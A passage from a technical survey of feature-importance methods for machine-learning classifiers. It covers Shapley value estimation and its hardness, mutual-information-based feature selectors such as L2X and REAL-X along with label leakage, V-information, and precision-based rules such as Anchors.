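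All of these methods fix the rule for drawing subsets in advance. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each subset based on the results so far. It keeps a statistical model of v, including the uncertainty in each unknown v(S), and evaluates the subset that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This method needs fewer evaluations, but choosing each subset is slow, and a single run of 2,048 evaluations could take 23 hours.

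Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, cut that overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634 while keeping about the same accuracy, partly by modelling only the odd part of v. On 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features, their adaptive method matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. When each evaluation took a tenth of a second or more, the adaptive method was more accurate for the same total time, but at a hundredth of a second OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. A small image classifier with a grey baseline can process many masked images at once, so OddSHAP is probably faster for it. The adaptive method makes more sense for large models, or when each v(S) is an average over many runs.

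### Learned explainers

The methods above repeat the full computation for every input. A user who needs thousands of explanations could instead train a second network, called an explainer, to output all d Shapley values for an input in one forward pass. FastSHAP introduced this approach in 2022, and ViT-Shapley adapted it to vision transformers in 2023.

The training uses KernelSHAP's regression. Write φ_i(x) for the explainer's output for feature i at input x, and v_x for the value function at x. Training minimises the average of

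[ v_x(S) − v_x(no features) − sum of φ_i(x) over i in S ]²

over random inputs x and random subsets S, drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. It needs no examples of correct Shapley values, which would be too expensive to produce. If the explainer were flexible enough to reach the minimum, and its outputs had the right total, they would be the exact Shapley values for every input.

The gain in speed is large. In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) found that FastSHAP and their own explainer each took 1.42 seconds to explain 1,000 small photographs of house numbers. They also proved that their explainer's average error shrinks as its training loss approaches the loss of the exact values. But we usually don't know the loss of the exact values, and a small average error doesn't rule out a large error on one image. A learned explainer produced the inaccurate conditional values in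 the user study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues.

Panda and colleagues report a 27% average improvement over FastSHAP on a test that reveals pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the classifier becomes accurate. But their explainer computes weighted Shapley values, which give some subset sizes more influence than others and need not add up to the difference between v(all features) and v(no features). The result is evidence that a different score does better on this test, but it doesn't show that their explainer estimates ordinary Shapley values more accurately.

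In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) train a model that is a sum of terms, each depending on one feature or a small group of features. During training, a term is included in the sum only when all its features are known. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of the terms that contain it, each divided by the number of features in that term. On artificial data with ten features, this method was more accurate than FastSHAP.

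Such a model only works if a sum of small terms can reproduce the original network, and for images it often can't. Enouen and Liu trained an ordinary image network to recognise 200 bird species, and it reached 65.0% accuracy. A version that added up separate contributions from single patches reached 33.2%, and allowing blocks of 3 × 3 patches raised this only to 46.8%. They conclude that Shapley values oversimplify what the network does. They acknowledge that some of the gap may come from their choice of architecture. But one number per patch can't show which patches work together, even if we compute it exactly.

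*OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends learned explainers to networks whose inputs and outputs are functions over a region of space. Its explainer trains on Shapley values at several grid resolutions, so that one explainer can work on grids of different sizes.

### How hard are exact values?

Complexity theory studies how the running time of the best possible algorithm grows with the size of the problem. A polynomial-time algorithm runs in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and logic puzzles. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem exists only if P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

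Marzouk and colleagues determined how hard it is to compute exact Shapley values for several models. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the table are for an empirical distribution, which gives each row of a dataset equal probability.

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, linear regression, or tree ensemble that predicts a number | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
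| Tree ensemble that predicts a class | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Network with sigmoid units | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = coNP | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = coNP | NP-hard for independent features |
| Recurrent network with ReLU units | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard for independent features |

For decision trees, whether exact Shapley values are feasible to compute depends on the value function. For neural networks, even baseline Shapley values are hard to compute if the units apply sigmoid or ReLU, two common functions, to their inputs, or if the network is recurrent, meaning that it reads a sequence one element at a time. This is true even though each v(S) takes only one run of the network.

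The proof for networks uses weighted voting. Suppose three voters have 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 4. The third voter can never change the outcome. Deciding whether a given voter is powerless in this way is coNP-complete when there are many voters and large weights. Marzouk and colleagues construct a network, an input and a baseline for which v(S) imitates the vote of the group S. The voter's Shapley value then exceeds a known threshold exactly when the voter has some power, so a fast algorithm for computing the value would also solve the voting problem quickly.

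*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) showed that computing exact Shapley values can be intractable even for logistic regression with independent features. Logistic regression is equivalent to a network with a single sigmoid unit, so the difficulty isn't limited to large or deep networks.

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied which aspect of a network's structure causes this difficulty in binarized networks, where all weights and unit outputs are −1 or +1. They rewrote these networks as tensor networks, chains of small arrays that an algorithm can multiply together efficiently. Marginal Shapley values remain hard to compute even when the depth, or number of layers, is constant. They take polynomial time if the width, the number of units per layer, stays below a fixed limit. If a measure of sparsity (how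 many inputs must agree before a unit switches on) also has a fixed limit, the computation stays efficient even for arbitrarily large networks. The result identifies width as the main obstacle in binarized networks, but it doesn't make Shapley values easy to compute for image classifiers, which generally have wide layers and ordinary weights.

### Hardness in practice

These results concern the worst case over all networks of a given type, and Shapley values may be much easier to compute for a particular network. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, use an algorithm that handles many subsets at once. It starts with all subsets in one group and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on v for the whole group by tracking the possible range of values through the network layer by layer. It uses these to calculate limits on the Shapley values. The algorithm then splits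 the group into subsets that contain a chosen feature and subsets that don't, and repeats until the limits are close enough or meet.

For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with the image cut into an 8 × 8 grid, the algorithm computed exact baseline values in 34 seconds despite the 2^64 subsets. It succeeded because v was constant over very large groups of subsets. The choice of image and baseline probably helped, because the digits' background and the baseline were both black, so revealing an empty square changed nothing. On tabular data, the algorithm computed exact marginal values with up to 25 features. On one dataset with 60 features, it got within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but it failed on three datasets with fewer features. The method is still far from handling photographs with 196 patches, but researchers can already use its exact values to check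 faster estimates.

Shapley values can also be approximated despite worst-case hardness. Permutation sampling gets within 0.05 of the true value after 2,950 orders for every network with outputs between 0 and 1, including the ones in the hardness proofs. But it can't guarantee a small relative error, such as getting every value within a factor of two. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* explains why by comparing a v that is always 0 with one that is 1 on a single unknown subset and 0 on all others. Every Shapley value is 0 in the first case, but the features in that subset have positive values in the second. A relative guarantee would require telling these cases apart, which could mean trying all 2^d subsets. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that relative approximation is intractable even for some very restricted classifiers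 with yes-or-no features.

The difficulty disappears if nonzero Shapley values can't be extremely small. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) shows this for a class of database queries, but it isn't guaranteed for neural networks in general. With 196 patches and a special subset of size 98, the positive values would be around 10^−60.

Most users can safely treat such a value as zero. The difference matters more to an auditor who wants to show that a network never uses a feature. If revealing the feature changes nothing in any of 2,950 random orders, the auditor can be 95% confident that it has an effect in at most about one order in a thousand. This is good evidence that the feature rarely matters for this input, but sampling alone can't prove that it never does.

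## How does mutual information define importance, and how is it estimated?

Claude Shannon introduced mutual information in 1948 to calculate how much information a noisy communication line can carry. Unlike Shapley values, which divide a total among individual features, mutual information scores a whole set of features at once. This makes it a natural tool for choosing a small set to show someone.

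### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The entropy of a class label Y measures our uncertainty before we see any features:

H(Y) = sum over classes a of P(Y = a) × log2[ 1 / P(Y = a) ].

The logarithm measures the surprise of learning that the class is a. It is large for a rare class and zero for a class that is certain. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The three-bit classifier outputs 1 only when X1 = X2 = 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so its output has entropy 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits.

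The conditional entropy H(Y | X_S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the features in S. To compute it, we find the entropy of Y among the inputs that share each possible x_S, and average these entropies by how often each x_S occurs. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Y; X_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S).

The uncertainty about the classifier's output f after seeing x_S depends only on the conditional class probability p_S(x). If h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, then I(f; X_S) is h of the overall share of class 1, minus the average of h(p_S(x)) over inputs x from D. In the example, X1 = 0 determines the output, while X1 = 1 leaves both classes equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each value of X1 occurs half the time, so the average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits and I(f; X1) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

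Mutual information is never negative, but a single observation can increase uncertainty about the output. At (1,1,1), learning that X1 = 1 raises the entropy of the output from 0.811 bits to 1 bit, even though it doubles the probability of the actual output. The drop in entropy at one input is therefore a poor measure of local importance.

### One feature, several scores

We can score feature i by I(Y; X_i), the information it carries alone, or by what it adds to features we already know. The latter is the conditional mutual information:

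I(Y; X_i | X_S) = H(Y | X_S) − H(Y | X_S, X_i).

The two scores can differ by the maximum possible amount. In the earlier example, the output is the XOR of two fair bits (1 exactly when they differ), so I(Y; X1) = 0 but I(Y; X1 | X2) = 1 bit.

In the three-bit example, where X3 is a noisy copy of X1, the scores are:

| Feature | Information alone (bits) | Information given the other two (bits) |
|---|---|---|
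| X1 | 0.311 | 0.234 |
| X2 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| X3 | 0.172 | 0 |

X1 scores lower when we know the other features, because X3 already reveals most of the information in X1. X2 scores higher, because it determines the output whenever X1 = 1. X3 adds nothing once we know X1, so X1 and X3 together carry the same 0.311 bits as X1 alone. If X3 were a perfect copy of X1, X1 would also add nothing once we knew the other features, and we would discard both if we ranked features by the last column.

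Scoring features in sets avoids this problem. X2 and X3 together carry 0.577 bits, while X1 and X2 together carry all 0.811 bits, so {1, 2} is the best pair. To get one number per feature, one could still compute Shapley values with mutual information as the value function.

### Choosing features for each input

A single set of features for all inputs suits global questions, but the pixels that matter in a photograph depend on where the object is. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) proposed L2X, which chooses k features separately for each input. A selector takes the whole input x and outputs a subset S of k features, and the aim is to find the selector that maximises I(Y; X_S).

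They proved that the ideal selector picks, for each x, the k features that minimize the expected surprise at the classifier's output. If the classifier outputs a definite class, these are the k features that make that class most probable. With k = 1 in the three-bit example, the ideal selector reveals whichever of X1 and X2 is 0, because a single 0 determines the output. If both are 1, it reveals either one, which leaves 1 bit of surprise. Both are 1 for a quarter of inputs, so the average surprise is 0.25 bits. One feature per input therefore seems to provide 0.561 bits, far more than the 0.311 bits that any fixed feature provides.

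For real data we don't know P(Y | x_S), so L2X trains a second network, the predictor, to estimate it. The predictor receives x with all unselected features set to zero and outputs a probability Q for each class. L2X maximises the average of log Q(Y | x_S), where Q(Y | x_S) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the classifier's output.

This average can't exceed the one we would get from the true probabilities P. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of log(Q/P) is at most the log of the average of Q/P (Jensen's inequality). The average of Q/P under P is the sum of the probabilities Q, which is 1, so the average of log(Q/P) is at most log 1 = 0. For example, if the true probability of class 1 is 0.5 and the predictor outputs 0.7, the average log score is −1.13 bits instead of −1. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class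 Model Interpretation*, reused this bound and wrote out the shortfall, which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q and is zero only if Q equals P. Adding H(Y) to the predictor's average log score therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and training both networks raises this bound.

A practical obstacle is that networks learn by making small changes, while a feature is either in S or out of it. L2X gets around this as follows:

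1. The selector gives every feature a weight.
2. We add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the log of each weight. The feature with the largest total is then a random draw with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Instead of keeping only the largest, we apply a softmax, a smooth function that gives the winner a value near 1 and the others values near 0.
4. We repeat this k times, take the largest value that each feature received, and multiply the input by these values.

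The result is close to a random set of at most k features, but it changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training works. After training, L2X leaves out the noise and returns the k features with the largest weights. For each input, this takes one pass through the selector, whereas KernelSHAP needs thousands of runs of the classifier.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews average 231 words, and L2X picked ten words from each. With the other words blanked out, the network made the same prediction for over 90% of reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the full text. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, keeping four of 49 image patches preserved 95.8% of a classifier's predictions.

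These are good results for such small selections, but agreement is a weak test because the selector processes the whole review before it picks any words. If the network classifies a mixed review as positive, the selector can pick ten positive words, and people who read them will agree with the network whether or not those words led to its classification.

### Signalling through the selection

The problem becomes worse when the selector and the predictor train together. Suppose the selector in the three-bit example reveals X3 whenever the classifier outputs 1 and X1 whenever it outputs 0. The predictor can ignore the revealed value and predict 1 exactly when the revealed feature is X3. This makes it always right after seeing one feature, which maximizes L2X's objective, but the explanation for every input in class 1 would be X3, which the classifier never uses.

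The bound allows this because the predictor receives only inputs masked by this selector. The best prediction for these inputs is the probability of Y given both x_S and the selector's choice of S. L2X therefore maximises the information carried jointly by the revealed values and the choice of features, and the choice alone can carry all of it. This problem can't occur when S is the same for every input, because a constant choice carries no information.

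Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the training rewards the selector for using its choice of feature as a code for the class. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature incurs a penalty, then the optimal solution never selects more than one feature, because the selector can assign a different feature to each class.

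They also showed this in practice by training L2X on handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and letting it reveal only one pixel per image to the predictor. The predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a network given all 784 pixels. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so nearly all the information must have come from the pixel's position.

Jethani and colleagues introduced a test called EVAL-X to detect such codes. It trains a separate predictor on images in which each pixel is hidden with probability one half, regardless of the image. These random masks carry no information about the class, so the predictor has no code to learn. With enough data and capacity, it approaches the true probability of the label given any set of revealed pixels. The test then measures the predictor's accuracy when it sees only the pixels the selector chose. Their method REAL-X uses the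 same kind of predictor during training, so the selector has to find pixels whose values are informative.

The table gives accuracy on the digits. INVASE is an earlier method that penalises each selected feature instead of fixing k, and BASE-X is REAL-X with joint training restored.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
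| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The comparison with BASE-X matters most, because it shows that REAL-X's advantage comes from training the predictor separately. The evaluation favours REAL-X, however, because REAL-X optimises almost exactly what EVAL-X measures.

A test on chest X-rays avoids that circularity. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X selects medically relevant regions, though it doesn't show whether a given classifier uses them.

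Joint training can also lead a selector to omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will survive, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can reveal the scan or the X-ray and leave out troponin, because the predictor can infer from that choice whether troponin was abnormal. In artificial data with a feature that plays the same role, REAL-X selected that feature for every input, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%.

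### What counts as a leak?

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the selector's choice can still depend on features it doesn't reveal. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) call any such dependence a leak. They proved that a selector has no leaks if and only if the probability of choosing S depends only on the values in x_S.

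The ideal one-feature selector in the three-bit example fails this condition. It reveals X1 = 1 only when X2 is also 1, because if X2 were 0, it would reveal X2 instead. Anyone who knows this rule can infer from "X1 = 1" that the output is 1, although the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given X1 = 1 alone. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if every combination of feature values is possible, a leak-free selector that reveals exactly one feature can't use the input to choose it. One feature can therefore provide at most 0.311 bits without leaks. The other 0.25 bits of the apparent 0.561 come from choosing with knowledge of the hidden features.

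They tested existing methods on ten fair bits, with a label that depends on the products of five pairs. The problem is small enough to compute the best accuracy a leak-free selector can reach with any number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, even though two features are not enough to determine the label under its formula.

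Their own method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), reveals features step by step, using only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop and what to reveal next. For the three-bit classifier, it could always reveal X1, stop if X1 = 0, and otherwise reveal X2. This gives the correct output every time with 1.5 features on average. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of revealed pixels or patches.

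Avoiding leaks can make an explanation longer than necessary. At (1,0,1), SUWR would reveal X1 = 1 and then X2 = 0, although X2 = 0 alone determines the output. Someone who wants the shortest sufficient reason for one decision would prefer the leaky selector's answer. A leak matters more when people treat the hidden features as irrelevant, because those features may have determined which features people were shown.

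Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, list REAL-X as free of leakage. This seems to contradict Oosterhuis and colleagues, but the two papers define leakage differently. Ellinson and colleagues count it as leakage if the predictor can exploit the way features are hidden. REAL-X avoids this because its predictor is trained on random masks, so it can't learn a code from the selector's choice of features. Under Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition, there is leakage whenever that choice depends on hidden features. It does in both REAL-X and Hide&Seek, because their selectors take in the whole input.

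Hide&Seek returns to joint training, which is faster, but fills hidden features with random values from the data. With a fixed fill value such as zero, a selector can hide a switch feature whenever the switch is negative, and the predictor learns that exactly zero means "negative". Ellinson and colleagues prove that a jointly trained selector can hide a switch with two equally likely settings half the time without losing accuracy. INVASE came close to this, identifying the switch for about 51% of inputs, while Hide&Seek's median was 100%. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 inputs, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and over an hour for INVASE.

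The argument that random filling prevents leakage in Hide&Seek assumes that each feature is either fully kept or fully replaced, and that replacements come from the conditional distribution given the kept features. Hide&Seek instead blends real and random values and draws each feature independently, so the evidence that it works is experimental. That evidence is mixed for strongly correlated data. On credit-card records with artificial labels, Hide&Seek did better than INVASE on the three tasks with a switch, but on one task without a switch it found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found them all.

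Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, say that an explanation encodes if learning that the selector chose S changes the probability of the label, even when we already know x_S. We can measure this signalling in bits as the conditional mutual information between the label and the event that the selector chose S, given x_S. For the ideal one-feature selector in the three-bit example, this is 1 bit when the selector reveals X1 = 1 and zero otherwise, or 0.25 bits on average.

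They also found that if an explanation can include as many features as it needs, the one with the highest EVAL-X score never encodes. But when the number of features is limited, an explanation that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. In the three-bit example, the leaky selector would score better under EVAL-X, with an average surprise of 0.25 bits, compared with 0.5 for always revealing X1. Puli and colleagues developed another score, STRIPE-X, that always ranks explanations without encoding higher. They used it to show that a large language model's explanations of the sentiment in film reviews encode, even when the prompt asks for explanations that don't.

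People can also exploit EVAL-X on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that builds explanations from words statistically typical of the class the model predicted. The method needs only the model's predicted label, yet with 10 to 100 words per text, its explanations scored well enough to escape detection.

Methods without a trained selector can have the same problem. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines methods that score features by how much they support one class, as Shapley values usually do. The top features made the label easier to predict than the full input did, by more than errors in the evaluating model could explain. This excess did not appear when features were scored by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes. The result is a good reason not to judge an explanation only by how well someone can predict the class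 from it. Another remedy is to train an opponent that selects misleading features, as Wäldchen and colleagues do.

### How much information can a sample prove?

Even with a fixed set of features, someone has to estimate mutual information from data. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a method takes N samples of two variables and outputs a number that is at most their true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, this number will be no more than

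2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96% probability, even if the true value is far larger. With a million samples, the limit is about 33 nats, or 47 bits.

Their proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also one on entropy. Suppose a variable has an enormous number of rare values, and a second variable keeps the common values but spreads the remaining probability over only on the order of N² rare ones. By the same calculation as in the birthday problem, N samples from either variable will probably contain no rare value twice, so the two sets of samples look alike. The second variable's entropy, however, is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that avoids overestimating the second variable's entropy must therefore give a low bound for the first too.

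Ozair, Lynch and colleagues point out in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. By the formula above, proving that two variables share 100 nats would take at least 4 × 10^20 samples. This is a serious problem for comparing successive video frames, which share a lot of information.

This problem is much smaller for feature importance, because a class label has little entropy. I(Y; X_S) is at most 1 bit for two classes, 3.3 bits for ten and just under 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, for a thousand. With 50 samples, the formula allows values up to 12.8 nats, so it doesn't rule out any of these. We can also estimate H(Y) easily by counting how often each class occurs.

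The remaining difficulty is estimating H(Y | X_S), which requires the probability of each class given x_S. Counting classes among inputs with the same x_S doesn't work if S is half of a photograph, because every x_S in the dataset is probably unique. Every half would then seem to carry all of H(Y), even if the pixels were pure noise. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same lack of matching inputs with their diabetes patients.

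The alternative is to train a predictor and measure its average log loss on new data. Subtracting this loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error, by the argument behind L2X. Good predictions therefore show that the features carry information about Y, but poor predictions are inconclusive because the predictor may have failed to learn the relationship. When we explain a classifier, we can at least produce training data for the predictor by running the classifier on all the unlabelled inputs we have.

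Comparing feature sets is also difficult because a single predictor must handle up to 2^d subsets of d features and may be better at some than others. One set of pixels may then appear more informative than another just because the predictor learned it better. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against models trained separately on each subset and found similar results, but this check is only feasible with few features.

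### Counting only the information a predictor can use

One response is to make the predictor part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain design. (V has nothing to do with the value function v.) They define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) as the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The V-information is the difference:

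I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear models with fixed Gaussian errors, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and V-information with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with any label as the original text. For a realistic family of language models, the encrypted message has close to zero V-information and the original has much more. Decryption therefore increases V-information, although no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y.

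XOR is a simple example of this. If V is logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, its best prediction from two fair bits is always 0.5. The V-information is therefore 0, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If we add the product X1 × X2 as a third input, logistic regression can fit XOR as closely as we like, and the V-information becomes 1 bit.

V-information is also easier to estimate. If log-probabilities always lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N samples is within

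4R + 2B × square root of [ 2 ln(1/δ) / N ]

of the true value. R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the error. For linear models this gives a useful guarantee. Large neural networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so for them R may be too large for the guarantee to mean much.

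A predictor's average surprise on new data measures what that kind of predictor can use, so V-information makes explicit an assumption that L2X and EVAL-X also make. The result depends on V, the chosen family of predictors. If a loan application reveals the applicant's sex only through a complicated combination of columns, the V-information about sex will be close to zero for a linear family, even though the bank's network may rely on that combination. An auditor should therefore choose a family at least as powerful as the classifier being audited and accept a weaker guarantee.

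## How does precision define importance, and how are precise feature sets found?

Mutual information averages over all inputs, so it can't show which facts led a bank's model to refuse one particular loan applicant. A rule can, such as "the model refuses nearly everyone with this income and this much debt". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) calls such a rule an anchor. It is a set of conditions that x meets and under which the classifier nearly always gives the same output as it does for x. In one of the paper's examples, a network rates the review "This movie is not bad" as positive. The words "not" and "bad" form an anchor because the network also rates nearly all similar sentences containing both words as positive.

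Suppose the conditions fix the features in S at their values in x. The precision of S at x is then

P[ f(y) = f(x), given that y_S = x_S ], with y drawn from D.

The precision of S is p_S(x) if f(x) = 1 and 1 − p_S(x) if f(x) = 0. The coverage of S is the probability that an input drawn from D agrees with x on S, so it measures how often the rule applies. At (1,1,1) in the three-bit example, {1} has coverage 0.5 and precision 0.5, while {1,2} has coverage 0.25 and precision 1. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the largest coverage among those with precision of at least 0.95.

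In classifier evaluation, precision is the share of inputs flagged as positive that really are positive. The word has the same meaning here if we treat the rule as the classifier and f's output as the truth. The rule flags every input that agrees with x on S, and its precision is the share of those inputs that f puts in the same class as x. Because this precision is measured against f's output rather than the true labels, a rule can have perfect precision even if f is usually wrong.

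### From certainty to high probability

Research on formal explainability, which seeks explanations with mathematical guarantees, started from a stricter requirement. A sufficient reason for f(x) is a feature subset S such that every input that agrees with x on S gets the same class as x. Some papers call this an "abductive explanation" or "prime implicant", often only if removing any feature from S would make it insufficient. If D gives every input nonzero probability, the sufficient reasons are exactly the sets with precision 1. Otherwise, a set can have precision 1 without being a sufficient reason. For example, if X3 were a perfect copy of X1, {2,3} would have precision 1 at (1,1,1), but it would not be a sufficient reason because the classifier outputs 0 on (0,1,1), an input with probability 0.

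Guaranteeing a classifier's output can require fixing a very large set of features. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a classifier that adds up 1,000 binary features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the output is 1 if the total is at least 1,250. If every feature of x is 1, the smallest sufficient reason contains 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if only the first feature is fixed and the others are fair coin flips, about 500 of them will be 1, so the first feature alone has precision above 0.999999.

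A set of features is delta-sufficient if its precision is at least delta, and a feature is important if it belongs to a small delta-sufficient set. This method gives a set of features instead of a score for each one, and several sets may qualify. At (1,1,1) in the three-bit example with delta = 0.9, no single feature is delta-sufficient, but {1,2} has precision 1 and {2,3} has precision 0.9. Both pairs are therefore smallest delta-sufficient sets, and X3 belongs to one of them although the classifier never uses it. If we drew hidden features independently of the known ones, {2,3} would have precision 0.5 and X3 would no longer count as important, which agrees with its marginal Shapley value of zero.

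We could call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) points out that many features can pass this test, which makes it a poor way to rank them. In the 1,000-feature example, every feature passes, because any 250 of the light features complete a sufficient reason. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) proves that the test is also NP-hard, even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the output. A fast algorithm exists for decision trees, but deciding whether several given features occur together in one minimal sufficient reason is NP-complete even for trees.

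### Precision can fall when we learn more

A sufficient reason stays sufficient when we add features to it, but a set with precision below 1 can become less precise. If we drop X3 from the example, the classifier outputs 1 only if two fair bits are both 1, so the input x = (1,0) gets output 0. With nothing known, precision is 0.75, because three of the four inputs get output 0. Once we know that X1 = 1, the output depends only on X2, and precision falls to 0.5. When we know both bits, precision is 1. With delta = 0.75, the empty set is therefore valid, {1} is not, and {1,2} is.

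This undermines the standard way to find a minimal set. To find a minimal sufficient reason, we can start with all the features and repeatedly remove any feature whose removal leaves the set sufficient. If the current set contains a smaller sufficient reason, every set between the two is also sufficient, so we can remove at least one more feature. The procedure therefore stops only when the set is minimal.

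*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with delta below 1 in which the same procedure returns a set that is not minimal. There are three fair bits, and the classifier outputs 0 if exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. At (1,1,1), precision is 1 with all three bits known, 0.5 with any one or two of them, and 5/8 with none. If delta is 5/8, removing any one feature from the full set lowers precision below delta, so the procedure returns all three features even though the empty set is valid. To be sure that a set is minimal, we might have to check all of its subsets, and a set of 20 features has over a million.

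### The Anchors search

Anchors builds its rules upwards from the empty one:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that x meets, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of each extended rule by drawing inputs that satisfy it and running the classifier on them.
4. Keep the ten rules with the highest estimated precision.
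5. If the precision of one of these is above 0.95 with high confidence, record it, unless an earlier recorded rule has at least as much coverage.
6. Return to step 2, ignoring any extended rule with no more coverage than the best one recorded. Stop when no rules are left.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. To reduce the number of samples, Anchors uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision and draws more inputs only where they help to separate the best rules from the rest. The simplest version keeps one rule at a time. It samples from the rule with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other rule has the highest upper limit, and it stops when that upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit. Ribeiro and colleagues report search times from a few seconds to a few minutes.

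Anchors estimates precision from altered copies of the input, not from samples of the conditional distribution. For tables, it keeps the fixed columns from x and copies the rest from a random row, which is the marginal method. It would therefore give {2,3} a precision of about 0.5 at (1,1,1) instead of 0.9. For text, it replaces hidden words with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it divides the picture into segments and fills the hidden ones with a different picture. An anchor for a "beagle" prediction consisted of parts of the dog, and the network still predicted "beagle" when the rest of the picture put the dog underwater or gave it a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that these images are unrealistic and say that such explanations can't be compared across images.

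On three tabular datasets and three types of model, the anchor rules had average precision between 93.4% and 99.7% on new cases. Their coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, and was lowest for a neural network that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. The rules become long near a decision boundary. For one person to whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the rule listed nine of the twelve columns.

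Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, the students were right on 93% to 100% of the cases they answered, depending on the task. After seeing one explanation from LIME, which fits a linear model around x, they were right on 57.5% to 98.1%. They answered fewer cases with anchors (25% to 43%, against 54% to 89%), which is desirable if most cases fall outside the rule. This is better evidence of usefulness than most attribution methods have, although the participants had all studied machine learning and the image tasks used questions about only two pictures.

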